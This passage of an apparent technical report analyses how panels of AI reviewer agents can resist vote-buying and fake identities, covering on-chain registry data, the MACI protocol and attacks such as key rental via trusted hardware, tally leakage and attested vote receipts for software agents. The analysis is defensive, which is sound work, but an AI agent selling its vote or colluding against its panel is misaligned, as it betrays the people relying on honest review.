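| Rated agents with no reviews left after removing these | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of one review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

A shared funder is only a clue, because a cryptocurrency exchange that pays out withdrawals from an ordinary account is the first funder of many unrelated customers. Among agents that kept some reviews, the flagged reviews had raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9.1 on BSC, so they don't all look like praise that people bought for their own agents. The method also misses cheats who fund each account from a different source, so the true share could be higher or lower than the share in the table.

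Some groups, however, behaved in ways that are hard to explain innocently. On Base, Xiong and colleagues traced 80 accounts to one operator, who had funded them through a contract. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 never did anything again. On BSC, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 reviews, about three quarters of all reviews on that chain. The most persistent reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times.

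How much of this would nullifiers have prevented? Suppose the registry had required a nullifier made from the reviewer's secret and the id of the agent under review, so that each reviewer could rate each agent once. The numbers that Xiong and colleagues give for one group per blockchain allow an estimate:

| Group | Reviewers | Reviews written | Reviews left with one per reviewer and agent |
|---|---|---|---|
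| Ethereum | 9 | 90 | 27 |
| BSC | 20 | 21,863 | about 2,780 |
| Base | 80 | 800 | 800 |

The nullifier removes most repeated reviews on Ethereum and BSC. It removes none on Base, because the operator there used each account for only one review per agent. Anyone facing nullifiers would do the same, using a few more accounts.

Nor would it take many accounts. For an agent with *n* ratings and an average of *m*, an attacker who wants to lift the average to *t* on a scale that ends at 100 needs

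*k* = *n* × (*t* − *m*) / (100 − *t*)

top ratings, rounded up. An agent with four ratings and an average of 80 needs four more to reach 90, which costs about one cent on Base. Xiong and colleagues calculate that the median agent on each blockchain needs just one. In fact the registry doesn't even enforce a scale. Its most-reviewed agent has 1,552 reviews with an average of 99.9, and a single review with a score of about −155,000 would bring that to zero.

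### Limits per owner, deposits and attestations

Xiong and colleagues recommend making influence more expensive where more is at stake, for example through a deposit that a reviewer loses after a successful dispute. They also recommend capping influence per owner instead of per account. The registry would identify the owner from either the funding trail or an attestation, which is a signed statement from someone who has checked the owner's identity. They have not built or tested any of this.

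A deposit deters cheating only if the cheat can lose it. Suppose the submitter controls three of the five reviewers and gains 1,000 units from a false "accept", and a later dispute has a one in ten chance of overturning the verdict and taking both the gain and the deposits. The submitter then expects to gain 900 units and lose 0.3 deposits, so each deposit must be above 3,000 units to deter it. An honest reviewer would have to lock up the same amount, although it has only 10 units at stake in the result. The dispute also needs somebody who can tell that the verdict was wrong, and the panel exists because nobody can do that easily.

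Deposits can also replace identity. Kleros, a blockchain court that Gangemi and Manzano Kharman describe, draws judges at random, with chances proportional to their deposits, so splitting a deposit among a hundred accounts gains nothing. But someone who owns 60% of all deposits fills three of five seats on average, and can do so openly.

Grouping accounts by funder is easy and would have caught much of what happened in the registry. But those reviewers had no reason to hide who funded their accounts, and the rule would give them one. It would also penalize innocent users. An account linked to the platform Nookplot received 6,975 agent identities and passed 6,909 to different addresses. A limit of one vote per first holder would leave those thousands of users with a single vote between them.

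Attestations fit best with nullifiers. If each agent had to derive its secret from its owner's credential, all of an owner's agents would produce the same nullifier in a given poll. The contract would then accept one vote per owner without revealing the owner's identity. This is roughly what Jóźwik and Pouwelse do for citizens, and it seems the most promising option for a panel whose members are known companies. It moves the trust to the issuer, who must not give one owner two credentials. The software must also track the owner, not just the attestation, or an owner with a second attestation could vote twice. Liao and Kumar report a similar risk in MACI, where using attestations as nullifiers may let a user sign up or vote more than once. An owner who sets up three companies can probably still get three credentials.

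Zhang and colleagues limit trust between agents instead of counting identities. In their payment system, each agent sets a limit on how much it trusts certain others, and a payment must follow a path along which enough trust is left. Suppose honest agents have extended 10 units each to two accounts of an attacker. The attacker can then put at most 20 units of their money at risk at any one time, even if it opens thousands of accounts behind those two. In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, the exposure stayed within the limit. Zhang and colleagues mention an earlier system, SumUp, that limits votes in a similar way. On the panel, B, C and D would share one vote if honest agents had extended them only one vote's worth of trust in total. This approach requires some agents that everyone trusts from the start, and honest agents that don't extend trust to strangers too freely.

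## How the MACI protocol works, step by step

With Semaphore, reviewer A can prove its vote to the submitter by naming its nullifier before the vote appears. With MACI, A can still prove that it sent a certain vote, but not that the vote counted, because A may have secretly cancelled it and only the coordinator knows which votes are valid.

### Buterin's 2019 design

In *Minimal anti-collusion infrastructure*, Buterin starts with a registry, a smart contract that lists one public key per voter. Before supporting a new key, participants should check that it belongs to a legitimate voter and that this voter personally controls the private key, meaning they could print it out. Buterin calls this check a social norm, since no contract can verify who controls a key.

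Each voter also pays a deposit. Anyone who obtains a voter's private key can use it to sign their own address, publish the signature and take the deposit. Doing this also removes the voter from the registry. Buterin added this rule to discourage voters from giving anyone else access to their keys.

The coordinator, which Buterin calls the operator, publishes its own public key. It keeps a table of each voter's current key and vote. When voting opens, the table contains the registered keys and no votes, so anyone can reconstruct it.

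While voting is open, anyone can post messages encrypted with the coordinator's public key to a public ledger. A proper message contains a voter's number in the registry and a signed instruction, which either sets the voter's vote or replaces the voter's key. Voters mix in random data when they encrypt, so two messages with the same content look different.

After voting closes, the coordinator goes through the messages in the order in which they reached the ledger:

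1. It decrypts the message and skips it if the content makes no sense.
2. It checks the signature against the voter's current key in the table and skips the message if they don't match.
3. It enters the new vote or the new key in the table.

The coordinator then counts the votes in the final table using the voting rule, which can be a simple majority or any other function of the votes. The coordinator publishes the result with a zk-SNARK, which proves that applying these steps to the messages on the ledger gives this result. The proof would fail if the coordinator left out a message or made up a vote, but it doesn't reveal which messages were valid. A dishonest coordinator therefore can't falsify the result, though it can still tell bribers how people voted.

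### A paid vote that does not count

Suppose the submitter offers A money to vote "accept", and A wants to take the money and still vote "reject". A creates a second key pair and posts three messages:

| Message | Signed with | Coordinator's decision | A's key in the table | A's vote in the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Voting opens) | | | Old key | None |
| 1. Replace my key with the new one | Old key | Valid | New key | None |
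| 2. "Accept" | Old key | Invalid, since the old key no longer works | New key | None |
| 3. "Reject" | New key | Valid | New key | "Reject" |

A shows message 2 to the submitter and can prove that the message on the ledger contains "accept" and a signature from its registered key. The vote is still void because A changed its key in message 1, which it keeps secret. The submitter can't tell whether any of the many other encrypted messages on the ledger is an earlier key change by A, especially since A can post from any account.

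Even an honest seller can't prove how it voted. If A votes "accept" and never changes its key, the submitter still can't verify this, because a cheat could show the same evidence.

A could instead sell the private key. The submitter would then try to replace it with a key that only the submitter knows, but A could try to replace it first. Buterin gives the submitter a 50% chance of being first. This assumes that A wants to cheat the submitter, since a reviewer who is happy with the money has no reason to replace the key. The submitter could also take A's deposit, so A would want a higher price.

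Commenters on Buterin's post asked whether a simpler scheme would work. One suggested that voters cast a secret vote at registration, when someone checks their identity anyway. Buterin answered that he wants people to register once and use the same key in many votes, so that each extra vote costs little to run.

Another suggestion was that each voter agree on a secret encryption key with the coordinator, so that A can't prove its vote without giving up that key. But A could encrypt its vote with a different key, or a dishonest coordinator could claim that it did, and outsiders couldn't tell who was lying. Recording a commitment to the agreed key on the ledger would settle the dispute, but A could then use the commitment to prove its vote. Keys that voters can cancel avoid both problems, because the ledger fixes which messages count but A can never show that it has revealed all of its own.

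### What the argument assumes

MACI assumes that only A controls A's key. Buterin concedes that trusted hardware can break this assumption, because it can hold a key on terms that A can't change.

The coordinator must be honest, because it sees every key change. If it tells the submitter about message 1, the submitter knows that A's "accept" is void. The coordinator can also read votes as they arrive, so it could help a briber while voting is still open.

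Finally, A must have had a chance to change its key before casting the vote it sells. One commenter explained how A can sell its vote if it gets the first two messages onto the ledger. A votes "accept" in message 1, and in message 2 replaces its public key with one that has no private key. It then opens both messages for the submitter. No earlier message could have changed A's key, and nobody can sign for A afterwards, so the submitter knows that the vote counts. B can do the same with messages 3 and 4, because the submitter already knows that the first two aren't key changes by B.

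An honest message from C in fifth place ends this certainty, because as far as the submitter knows, it could be a secret key change by the next seller. But it can't be a key change by two sellers at once, so if D and E both vote "accept" right after it and cancel their keys in the same way, at least one of their votes must be valid. The submitter can offer each of them half the usual price and be sure of getting at least one valid vote.

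Buterin replied that voting software could change everyone's key as soon as voting opens, which would make it very hard for a particular voter to be first. The coordinator could also collect key changes privately and post them before the official start.

The deposit creates a similar problem. If A must use its registered key to withdraw the deposit after the vote, and the withdrawal is public, A can use it as evidence that it never changed its key. A commenter raised this too, but Buterin's proposal doesn't explain how withdrawals would work.

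### From the proposal to working contracts

Kendrick Tan, Koh Wei Jie and Chih-Cheng Liang wrote the first MACI code in late 2019 and early 2020 with grants from the Ethereum Foundation. The main reference for later work is the version 1.0 specification, MACI (2021), which the team wrote for an audit.

To sign up, A sends a public key to the main MACI contract. A second contract, the gatekeeper, checks whether A may register. It might require A to own a certain token or have an attestation from someone the organisers trust. Another contract gives A a budget of *voice credits* to spend on votes. MACI originally supported only quadratic voting, in which *n* votes for one option cost *n*² credits, so 3 votes cost 9. Since version 1.2 it has also supported ordinary voting.

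Each question has its own poll contract, and voters send their messages to it. Every message contains both a vote and a public key, unlike in Buterin's format. A voter who wants to keep the same key repeats it. Each message also has a serial number, called a *nonce*.

To encrypt a message, A needs a secret that it shares with the coordinator. In the ElGamal example, which works modulo 23, the coordinator's private key is 5 and its public key is 9. A picks a throwaway private key, say 3, and publishes 2³ = 8 along with its message. A then computes 9³ = 16, and the coordinator computes 8⁵ = 16, so both have the same secret. A encrypts the message with this secret and uses a new throwaway key each time.

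Privacy & Scaling Explorations' *Minimal Anti Collusion Infrastructure (MACI)* (2024) divides a poll into three stages. Voters sign up and vote while the poll is open. Once it closes, the coordinator processes the messages and adds up the votes on its own computer, and two further contracts check its proofs. When the last proof passes, the poll is final. The coordinator can't extend a running poll's deadline, but it can refuse to finish the count, and nobody else can finish it.

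### Counting from the last message backwards

In the software, unlike in Buterin's design, the coordinator processes messages from last to first, which changes how A can trick the submitter.

MACI's page on key changes gives the reason. Suppose the submitter recruits A before A signs up, and tells A to register and immediately replace its key with one the submitter owns. In Buterin's design, A would then lose its vote for good, because the coordinator would reject every later message signed with A's own key. The submitter could even write a contract that does both steps at once, leaving A no time to act in between. With reverse processing, A can still vote "reject" with its registered key just before the poll closes. The coordinator reads that message first, when the table still shows A's registered key, and accepts it.

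But reverse processing ruins the trick from the earlier table. Here are the same three messages again:

| Order of processing | Signed with | Coordinator's decision | A's vote in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message 3, "Reject" | New key | Invalid, since the table still has the old key | None |
| Message 2, "Accept" | Old key | Valid | "Accept" |
| Message 1, replace my key | Old key | Too late to affect the vote | "Accept" |

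A meant to cheat the submitter but has delivered the vote the submitter paid for. For its real vote to count under the new rule, A has to cast the paid vote first and the real vote afterwards, signing both with the registered key.

This is where the nonce comes in. The coordinator expects a voter's messages to have the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on in the order in which it processes them. A's real vote therefore needs number 1, even though A sends it last:

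| Order of processing | Nonce | Coordinator's decision | A's vote in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's second message, "Reject" | 1 | Valid | "Reject" |
| A's first message, "Accept", shown to the submitter | 1 | Invalid, since the next number should be 2 | "Reject" |

A doesn't need a second key for this. The submitter is now unsure what A might send later, so A needs a chance to act before the poll closes rather than before the submitter contacts it.

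The first-voter problem has also moved to the end of the poll. Suppose A sends the last message, which votes "accept" and replaces A's key with the submitter's. The coordinator accepts this message first and then rejects everything A sent earlier with the registered key, so A can prove its vote by opening just this message. Anyone can prevent this by posting another encrypted message after A's and before the deadline, because the submitter can't rule out that it came from A.

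Some of MACI's own explanations still use the old message order. In the 2021 specification, a voter called Alice casts a bribed vote that also changes her key, then votes freely with the new key. Under the reverse order that the same document requires, her free vote would be invalid and the bribed one would count. Kyle Charbonnet's introduction to MACI 1.0 has a similar example, which works under the new rule only if the bribed message has a wrong nonce. If people build voting software from these examples, votes that users meant to cancel could still count.

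### Proving the count in batches

A single proof for all the messages in a poll would need too much computing power, so the coordinator divides them into batches. If a poll has 12 messages and a batch holds 5, the coordinator makes three proofs, starting with the batch that contains the last messages.

After each batch, the coordinator publishes a commitment to its table, made by hashing the table's contents together with a random number. The next proof must start from that commitment. The random number makes the commitment change even when every message in the batch was invalid. Without it, the submitter could infer from an unchanged commitment that a paid vote in that batch had no effect.

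For each message, the proof covers the decryption and several checks, including the signature, the nonce and whether the voter has enough credits. A second series of proofs shows that the votes were added correctly. The coordinator commits to each subtotal without revealing it, since a subtotal for only a few voters could give away how they voted.

The coordinator must also prove that it hasn't left out or rearranged any messages. MACI used to store them in a Merkle tree for this purpose. It now uses a chain of hashes, which Aleksandar, in *Anonymous Poll Joining*, describes with this formula:

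*chainHash*ᵢ = H(*chainHash*ᵢ₋₁, *messageHash*ᵢ).

A simplified hash function shows how this works. It multiplies the previous value by 3, adds the new message and keeps the remainder after division by 11. If the starting value is 1 and the messages are 4 and 7, the first message gives 3 × 1 + 4 = 7. The second gives 3 × 7 + 7 = 28, which leaves a remainder of 6, so the contract stores 6. The coordinator would get 10 if it left out the first message and 1 if it swapped the two. With a real hash function, the coordinator has no practical way to find a different list of messages that produces the same final value.

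The contract stores the value at the end of each batch, so the coordinator can still prove the batches in reverse. According to ctrlc03 (2024), a pseudonymous developer who led the MACI team, checking *k* messages against a tree of height *h* takes *k* × *h* hashes, while the chain takes only *k*. For 1,000 messages and a tree of height 10, that is 1,000 hashes instead of 10,000. The coordinator also no longer pays for the transactions that assembled the tree.

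### Hiding the voter from the coordinator

In Buterin's design, the coordinator learns how every registered voter voted, since it sees each change of key. *Adding anonymization to MACI*, a follow-up to the 2019 proposal, aimed to take this knowledge away from it. A picks a secret number *s* and does two things:

1. A asks the coordinator to deactivate its key and sends H(*s* + 1). If the key was active, the coordinator stores this hash.
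2. Later, A proves in zero knowledge that it knows the secret behind one of the stored hashes. It reveals H(*s* + 2) as a nullifier and receives a new active key.

The two hashes look unrelated, so the coordinator can't connect the new key to the old one, as long as other voters do the same thing at about the same time. The nullifier stops A from getting two new keys for one old one.

The second step is difficult because A needs the list of stored hashes to make the proof, but seeing that list would tell A whether its deactivation had worked and let it prove to a buyer which of its keys was active. The coordinator can't make the proof for A either, because it would need *s*. The proposal therefore has A and the coordinator compute the proof together without either seeing the other's data. Only the coordinator receives the proof, and A never finds out whether the exchange succeeded.

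A later proposal, *Anonymization in MACI*, did without the joint computation. The research group 3327 then implemented anonymisation with ElGamal encryption, but Aleksandar, the group's lead researcher, reports that it made the contracts expensive to use. The group replaced it with a simpler scheme called *anonymous poll joining*:

1. A creates a new key pair for the poll.
2. A proves in zero knowledge that it knows the private key behind one of the keys in MACI's registry, without showing which one.
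3. A publishes a nullifier made from that private key, and the poll contract refuses anyone who tries to join with the same nullifier again.
4. The contract adds A's new key to the poll, and A votes with it.

Voice credits could still reveal which new key is A's. If A is the only voter with 37 credits, a new key with 37 credits must be A's. A can avoid this by claiming fewer credits than it has, or the organisers can give every key in the poll the same number. A also needs to join from a different blockchain account than the one it registered with.

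The coordinator still decrypts every vote, but it no longer knows whose vote it is. This protects reviewers who want to keep their votes private, but it doesn't stop A from selling its vote, because A can use its registered private key to prove which new key it created. If the coordinator also works for the submitter, it can then look up A's vote.

Aleksandar describes the nullifier as a hash of the private key alone, and MACI's reference for the joining function also calls it a "hashed private key". Such a nullifier would let anyone follow A from poll to poll, so Semaphore hashes the poll id as well. MACI probably does the same, since its documentation lists the poll id among the inputs to the current joining circuit. The documentation doesn't give the exact formula, though, so organisers who need this protection should check the code.

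Poll joining also makes key changes less useful, and *MACI v3 Design propoasl* recommended removing them. With reverse processing, a key change only cancels a voter's earlier messages, which a new vote can do just as well. Reverse processing is also awkward for voters, because someone who has voted on ten projects and wants to change one vote has to resend all ten with new numbers.

Without key changes, a briber can't make A sign its vote away at registration, so the coordinator could go back to processing messages in order. The proposal also considers the case where A gives the submitter a copy of its key. Suppose A has already sent votes numbered 1 to 4, and the submitter, not knowing this, sends its own votes numbered 1 to 10. The coordinator rejects the submitter's first four votes because it expects number 5 next. The submitter can overwrite some of A's choices but can't be sure which.

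The team adopted only part of this. According to MACI's version 3 documentation, the coordinator still processes messages in reverse. That rule exists because of key changes, so voters can probably still change their keys, though they hardly need to. *MACI Aragon Plugin*, by ctrlc03, Guilding and NicoSerranoP, gives only the possibility of voting again as the reason a voter has no receipt.

### MACI in real funding rounds

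MACI's main use so far has been *quadratic funding*, a way of dividing public money among projects. Under the standard formula, a project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. One person who gives $4 earns the project (√4)² = $4. Four people who give $1 each earn it (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = $16, including $12 in matching funds from the public pot. Projects can therefore gain a lot by paying people to make small donations. In announcing MACI 1.0, Koh Wei Jie described an alleged case from Gitcoin, a funding platform, where someone who stood to benefit from a grant appeared to offer 0.01 ETH on Twitter in exchange for matching funds.

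The first project to adopt MACI was clr.fund, which funds public goods for the Ethereum community. It had completed seven rounds by the time MACI version 1.0 came out. The seventh attracted more than $6,000 in contributions, and the eighth, then still running, had more than $20,000.

In 2024, ctrlc03 reported that three community rounds, EthMexico, EthTegucigalpa and Cryptoversidad, had together distributed nearly $30,000. That year, Gitcoin worked on adding MACI to its funding software and planned to use it for private grant rounds.

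These amounts are small. The 2024 reviews also don't give the number of voters or look at whether anyone tried to buy votes. They show that communities can complete a funding round with MACI, but provide no evidence about how much bribery it prevents.

Another round that year went wrong. Visitors to ETHDam, a conference in Amsterdam, voted on how to divide $10,000 among hackathon projects. As ctrlc03, in *ETHDam(n)*, recounts, the website wrongly told people that voting had ended. To check whether the contract still accepted votes, a member of the MACI team sent it an invalid one, with the point (1, 1) as its throwaway public key. This point isn't on the curve that MACI uses for its keys, but the contract didn't check for that. When the coordinator later tried to make its proof, the calculation included the fraction

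(1 + *y*) / (1 − *y*),

which has no value when *y* = 1. Without a proof, the round couldn't finish. Nor could the coordinator leave out the bad message, since MACI exists partly to prevent coordinators from doing that.

The team solved the problem by deploying new contracts and copying over every registration and message except the invalid one. Anyone could compare the two sets of contracts and see that nothing else was missing. The fix was possible partly because the voting tokens had no monetary value. It would have been much harder if the contracts had held real donations. The team has since added the missing check.

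A more worrying bug could have let coordinators censor votes. In early 2024, ctrlc03 announced that a review of version 1 had found this flaw, which was rated critical. The protocol itself was sound, but the bug in the code meant that voters using an affected version would not have had the protection that the documentation promised. A 2022 audit by HashCloak had found two serious flaws in the proof circuits and a way for an attacker to delay the results for a very long time.

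Polls have also been hard to run. The MACI team acknowledged that organisers essentially needed a developer to deploy the contracts and generate the proofs, which ruled MACI out for many projects. The team has since built a service that automates most of this.

Voters normally pay a transaction fee for each message. ctrlc03 and colleagues call these fees negligible on layer 2 networks, which are cheaper blockchains built on top of Ethereum, but warn that they can be higher on Ethereum itself. The team has built a relay that lets people vote for free once they have signed up. It collects messages, stores them outside the blockchain and posts only their hashes on-chain. A voter who suspects the relay of dropping a message can still send it directly to the contract. But if the relay posts a hash and then loses the original message, the coordinator may be unable to finish the poll.

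By March 2025 the team saw less interest in private voting for funding rounds and turned to DAOs, where a vote can move large sums. The team had also noticed that organisers usually set up a new registry for each vote, so a voter who sold a key gave up only that vote. Version 3 lets one registry serve many polls, each with its own entry rules and voice credits.

It also built a plugin for Aragon, a toolkit for running DAOs, and invited DAOs to try it. The plugin weights each vote by the number of tokens the voter holds, and voters register a MACI key from the wallet that contains their tokens. This links the key to the wallet, so the coordinator can see how each wallet's owner voted.

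According to MACI's documentation, a core development team maintains and improves version 3 and later. MACI resists collusion only if the coordinator is honest, according to the same documentation.

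## How a vote can still be bought

When A shows the submitter a vote, MACI keeps the submitter unsure whether that vote will count. This doubt protects the panel, but the submitter can try to remove the doubt or offer a bribe that works despite it.

### Renting out a key

*Minimal anti-collusion infrastructure* names two attacks that MACI doesn't stop. Both use trusted hardware, a processor that can prove which program it is running and keep that program's secrets from the processor's owner.

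In one attack, A sells its key to a program inside such hardware instead of to the submitter. Buterin doesn't say why this is worse than an ordinary sale, but the deposit is a likely reason. An ordinary buyer could use A's key to take the deposit, but A can check in advance that the program will only vote. A might still keep a copy of the key and use it to cancel the vote. In the other attack A can't do this, because its original key is held inside the hardware, which only allows a change to a key that the submitter knows.

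Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2023) showed in *DAO Decentralization* that this kind of arrangement is practical by building the first working *Dark DAO*, a secret cartel for buying votes on a blockchain. Dark DAOs had been only an idea since 2018. The program holds the sellers' keys. Sellers can use their keys as usual, but once they sell their vote on a proposal, only the buyer can sign ballots on it. The program exchanges the vote for the payment, so neither side has to trust the other. Outsiders can't tell sellers from other voters on the ledger. A seller's four transactions cost about a third of a cent in total.

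The prototype targeted Snapshot, a website where DAO members vote with signed messages and can often change their votes until voting ends. Key rental should work against MACI by the same logic. The coordinator accepts only messages signed with A's current key, so if the hardware signs one vote and nothing else, A cannot cancel it.

Rental also weakens the penalties that are supposed to discourage key sales. *MACI v3 Design propoasl* says that voters may have no reason not to sell their keys, and suggests computing each poll's key by adding the poll id to the voter's registered key. Anyone who bought A's key for one poll could then subtract the id to get the registered key, and use that to compute A's keys for all the other polls. But a Dark DAO lets the buyer use a key without seeing it, so A can sell a single vote and keep its deposit and its future votes.

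Secret ballots block Dal Bó's free bribe, but it becomes possible again once the hardware controls the votes. In the version Austgen and colleagues describe, the briber also pays a tiny sum to everyone who votes as told. If that sum is 0.01 units, A is always better off accepting, and the submitter gets all five votes for 0.05 units.

Key rental can also defeat quadratic voting. Someone with 256 tokens normally has √256 = 16 votes. If she lends 4 tokens to each of 63 people whose keys the hardware controls and keeps 4 herself, the group has 64 × √4 = 128 votes. The hardware ensures they all vote her way and return the tokens.

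The prototype has limits. Austgen and colleagues assumed that the hardware keeps data perfectly secret and left out attacks that infer the data from side effects, such as memory access patterns. The blockchain they used also shows who sends and receives each transaction. Organisers could pose as a briber to find out who is selling, but they would have to buy votes, which would put money into the market they want to shut down.

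In 2023, Austgen and colleagues didn't think Dark DAOs were a current threat, because a few large holders decided most DAO votes and a briber could deal with them directly, without a large cartel. That doesn't make a panel of five safe. The submitter only has to approach three reviewers, and can rely on the hardware to hold them to their promises.

Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues later built a general wallet for renting out keys (*Liquefaction*, 2024). An owner who rents out a vote through it can't override that vote. This breaks the assumption that each account belongs to one person. A register of unique humans doesn't fix the problem, because a voter can pass an iris scan and then let someone else decide how that account votes.

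### Proving that a voter has the whole key

A registry could try to reject keys that their owners don't really hold. An ordinary proof of knowledge isn't enough, because the hardware can produce the proof on A's behalf.

Buterin suggested a test with two envelopes. In the toy system from earlier, which multiplies powers of 2 modulo 23, suppose A's private key is 7 and its public key is 2⁷ mod 23 = 13. A splits 7 into 3 and 4, puts each number in a separate envelope and publishes 2³ = 8 and 2⁴ = 16. The verifier checks that 8 × 16 equals 13 modulo 23, then opens one envelope and checks the number inside against its published power, without learning anything about the whole key.

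If the key is locked in hardware, A can still write 3 in one envelope, publish 8 and work out that the other published number must be 16. But with numbers of realistic size, A can't find the 4 that belongs in the second envelope, so the verifier catches A half the time. After ten rounds with new splits, A's chance of getting through is 1 in 1,024. If the hardware filled both envelopes for A, A could open them and work out the key. The drawback is that somebody has to meet every voter in person.

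Proofs of *complete knowledge* do the same job remotely. They show that the prover has the secret in plain form, rather than just being able to use it. *SPoCK* (D'Antona, Hoffmann and Pietrzak, 2026) explains the idea behind earlier versions. The prover must run a huge number of inputs through a hash function. The proof assumes that hardware, or a group of machines computing jointly, can conceal only a fraction of these inputs. The prover must see the rest, which are enough to work out the secret, much as two points on a line are enough in RLN.

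This took so much computing that the earlier designers suggested using outdated Bitcoin mining machines. D'Antona and colleagues reduce the number of hashes by making the prover compute them one after another. Suppose A and the submitter each hold half of a key and the proof takes a million hashes in sequence. If each hash requires only one 50-millisecond exchange of messages between them, they need about 14 hours, while a computer that knows the key needs about a second. Trusted hardware doesn't have this delay, so D'Antona and colleagues also propose a variant that needs a lot of memory throughout. They say their scheme could potentially run on ordinary computers, but they don't claim to have a system ready for voters.

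A voter who has passed such a test can still put the key into hardware later, but the buyer can't know whether the voter kept a copy. But the test must cover the key used to vote. With MACI's anonymous poll joining, A could prove complete knowledge of its registered key and then join the poll with a new key created by the hardware. The nullifier would stop A from joining again with a key of its own. Deriving the poll key from the registered key, as in the version 3 proposal, would prevent this, because A could then always compute the poll key itself.

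### Being first or last

A voter who controls its own key can sometimes time its messages so that the submitter has no doubt the vote will count. Under the 2019 rules, the first voter in a poll can sell its vote with this certainty, because no earlier key change can have voided it. To prevent this, Buterin proposed having encrypted key changes reach the ledger before any votes.

Each hidden message can contain a key change for only one voter, so if *n* reviewers sell their votes and *h* hidden messages came before those votes, at least *n* − *h* of them must count. If all five reviewers sell, the submitter is sure of four votes when there is one hidden message. With three hidden messages it is sure of only two votes, which isn't a majority, and with five it can't be sure of any. Current versions of MACI process messages in reverse, so the same arithmetic applies to the messages at the end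 of the poll.

The hidden messages must also look as if they could come from the sellers. If everyone knows that the organiser posts five blank messages at the start of each poll, the submitter will ignore them. Messages that the coordinator collects from voters before the poll avoid this problem because they may contain real key changes.

A dishonest coordinator can also leak votes while the poll is still open. To prevent this, the version 3 proposal would split the coordinator's decryption key among several *guardians*, such as rival political parties, who would release their parts only after voting ends. According to the proposal, the coordinator would then learn the votes too late to collude with bribers. But this would stop only bribers who want to check votes before the poll closes, since a submitter who has promised to pay later can still ask the coordinator for the votes before paying.

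### What the tally gives away

A 5–0 tally reveals every ballot, and it is the usual result on a competent panel. If each reviewer independently reaches the right verdict 90% of the time, all five agree in 59% of votes. A panel of 101 such reviewers would be unanimous about once in 42,000 votes.

Split votes leak information as well. Suppose the submitter has paid A to accept a wrong result, the other four voters each reject it with 90% probability, and A is as likely to obey as to cheat by voting to reject. If the tally shows no votes to accept, A cheated. If it shows one or more, the submitter guesses that A obeyed. Across both cases, the submitter is right 83% of the time.

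If the panel announced only "accepted" or "rejected", the submitter's best guess would be right only 52% of the time. MACI's original design allows such an announcement, since the voting rule can return just the option with the most votes.

Publishing the tally also makes a cheap group bribe possible. Suppose the submitter promises each of the five reviewers 1 unit if the vote is 5–0. If reviewer A expects the other four to accept, A expects the submission to pass either way and may as well accept and collect the unit. If all five reason this way, the submitter buys the panel for 5 units without seeing any ballots.

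This bribe is fragile because it depends on what reviewers expect of one another. If only two of the others accept, A's vote to accept costs its operator 10 units and earns nothing. But the submitter loses nothing by making the offer, since it pays the bribe only if the vote is unanimous.

### Paying for the result

Even if the tally is hidden, a briber can offer to pay A if the panel accepts the submission, because everyone has to learn the outcome. Such a bribe gives A a reason to vote "accept" only to the extent that A's vote might decide that outcome.

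If the other four reviewers each vote at random with even odds, they split 2–2 in 6 of 16 cases, so A's vote decides the outcome with probability 0.375. With 100 other voters, that probability falls to about 0.08.

To see what this does to the price, suppose A's operator loses 10 units if the panel accepts the wrong result, and also puts a cost of 3 units on voting falsely, perhaps because it fears an audit. Let *p* be the chance that A's vote decides. If the submitter can see A's vote, it must offer more than 10*p* + 3. If it pays only on acceptance, the bribe *b* must satisfy

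*p* × (*b* − 10) > 3, or *b* > 10 + 3/*p*.

| | Panel of 5 | Panel of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that A's vote decides | 0.375 | 0.08 |
| Smallest bribe if the submitter can see A's vote | 6.75 | 3.8 |
| Smallest bribe if the submitter pays only on acceptance | 18 | 47.7 |

Secrecy raises the bribe a submitter must promise more than twelvefold on the large panel but less than threefold on the small one. The submitter doesn't always have to pay the larger bribe, since the panel may reject the result anyway, but secrecy still helps more on large panels.

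Real reviewers don't vote at random. If the other four each reject the wrong result with 90% probability, A's vote decides the outcome less than 5% of the time, and A would want a bribe of about 72 units. The submitter can avoid this by bribing A, B and C together. If A expects B and C to accept, its vote decides the outcome whenever D and E both reject, which happens 81% of the time. A little under 14 units is then enough for each of the three, or about 41 in total, which the submitter can easily afford with 1,000 units at stake.

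Austgen and colleagues describe several bribes of this type. A briber can set aside a fixed sum to share among the voters if its side wins. It can also run a campaign over several votes and pay only when it reaches a final goal, such as getting a particular person onto a committee that hands out funds.

Members of a cartel can profit from a vote without a briber. They can bet together that a token's price will fall, vote for something that makes it fall and share the profit. The operators of A, B and C could do something similar if they could bet on what happens to the product under review. A secret ballot does nothing to discourage this, because their profit comes from the market's reaction to the verdict.

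### Whether software can prove its vote more easily

In the 2019 discussion, a commenter suggested that bribers could pay voters to put a monitor on their computers or point a camera at the screen. Buterin answered that people would want a lot of money to put up with this and could still vote from another computer. He thought most of MACI's benefit would come from stopping bribes that work entirely online.

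His answer is less reassuring when the voter is software, because Reviewer A doesn't object to being monitored and its operator may already record everything it does. The operator could still copy A's key to a second machine and vote from there, so a log alone is weak proof of how A voted. The log becomes convincing if the key has never left trusted hardware.

The tools for this exist. Xia and colleagues list hardware attestation among the ways to show that an agent's blockchain transaction is correct, and describe ERC-7913, a standard for checking signatures made with keys that trusted hardware generated. They present these tools as ways to make agents trustworthy, and their use for selling votes is an inference from how they work. If A's program and key both sit in trusted hardware, the hardware could attest that the program signed a vote to accept and nothing else in the poll. A would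 then have a receipt even under MACI, without joining a Dark DAO. A human voter can rent out a key, but can't have the rest of their behaviour attested.

Proving a vote like this is probably much easier than proving that it was honest. Xia and colleagues note that current proof systems can't formally verify a 13-billion-parameter language model against its specification, as one can with a simple rule-based bot. The submitter only needs to know what A signed, which takes very little computation compared with running the model.

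Replaying A's run is weaker evidence. If A uses a public model with known inputs and a fixed random seed, the submitter may be able to reproduce the verdict by running the model again. This shows what the model concluded, but A's operator could have posted a different ballot. If the random number that encrypts the ballot comes from the same seed, the submitter in an ordinary encrypted vote could also recompute the encrypted ballot and find it on the ledger. With MACI, the submitter would know that A sent this message, but not whether A cancelled it.

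Some panels for software agents don't require any of this. ERC-8033, another standard that Xia and colleagues list, describes a council of agents that answers questions using commit-and-reveal and deposits. Once the agents reveal their votes, anyone can read them, including a briber.

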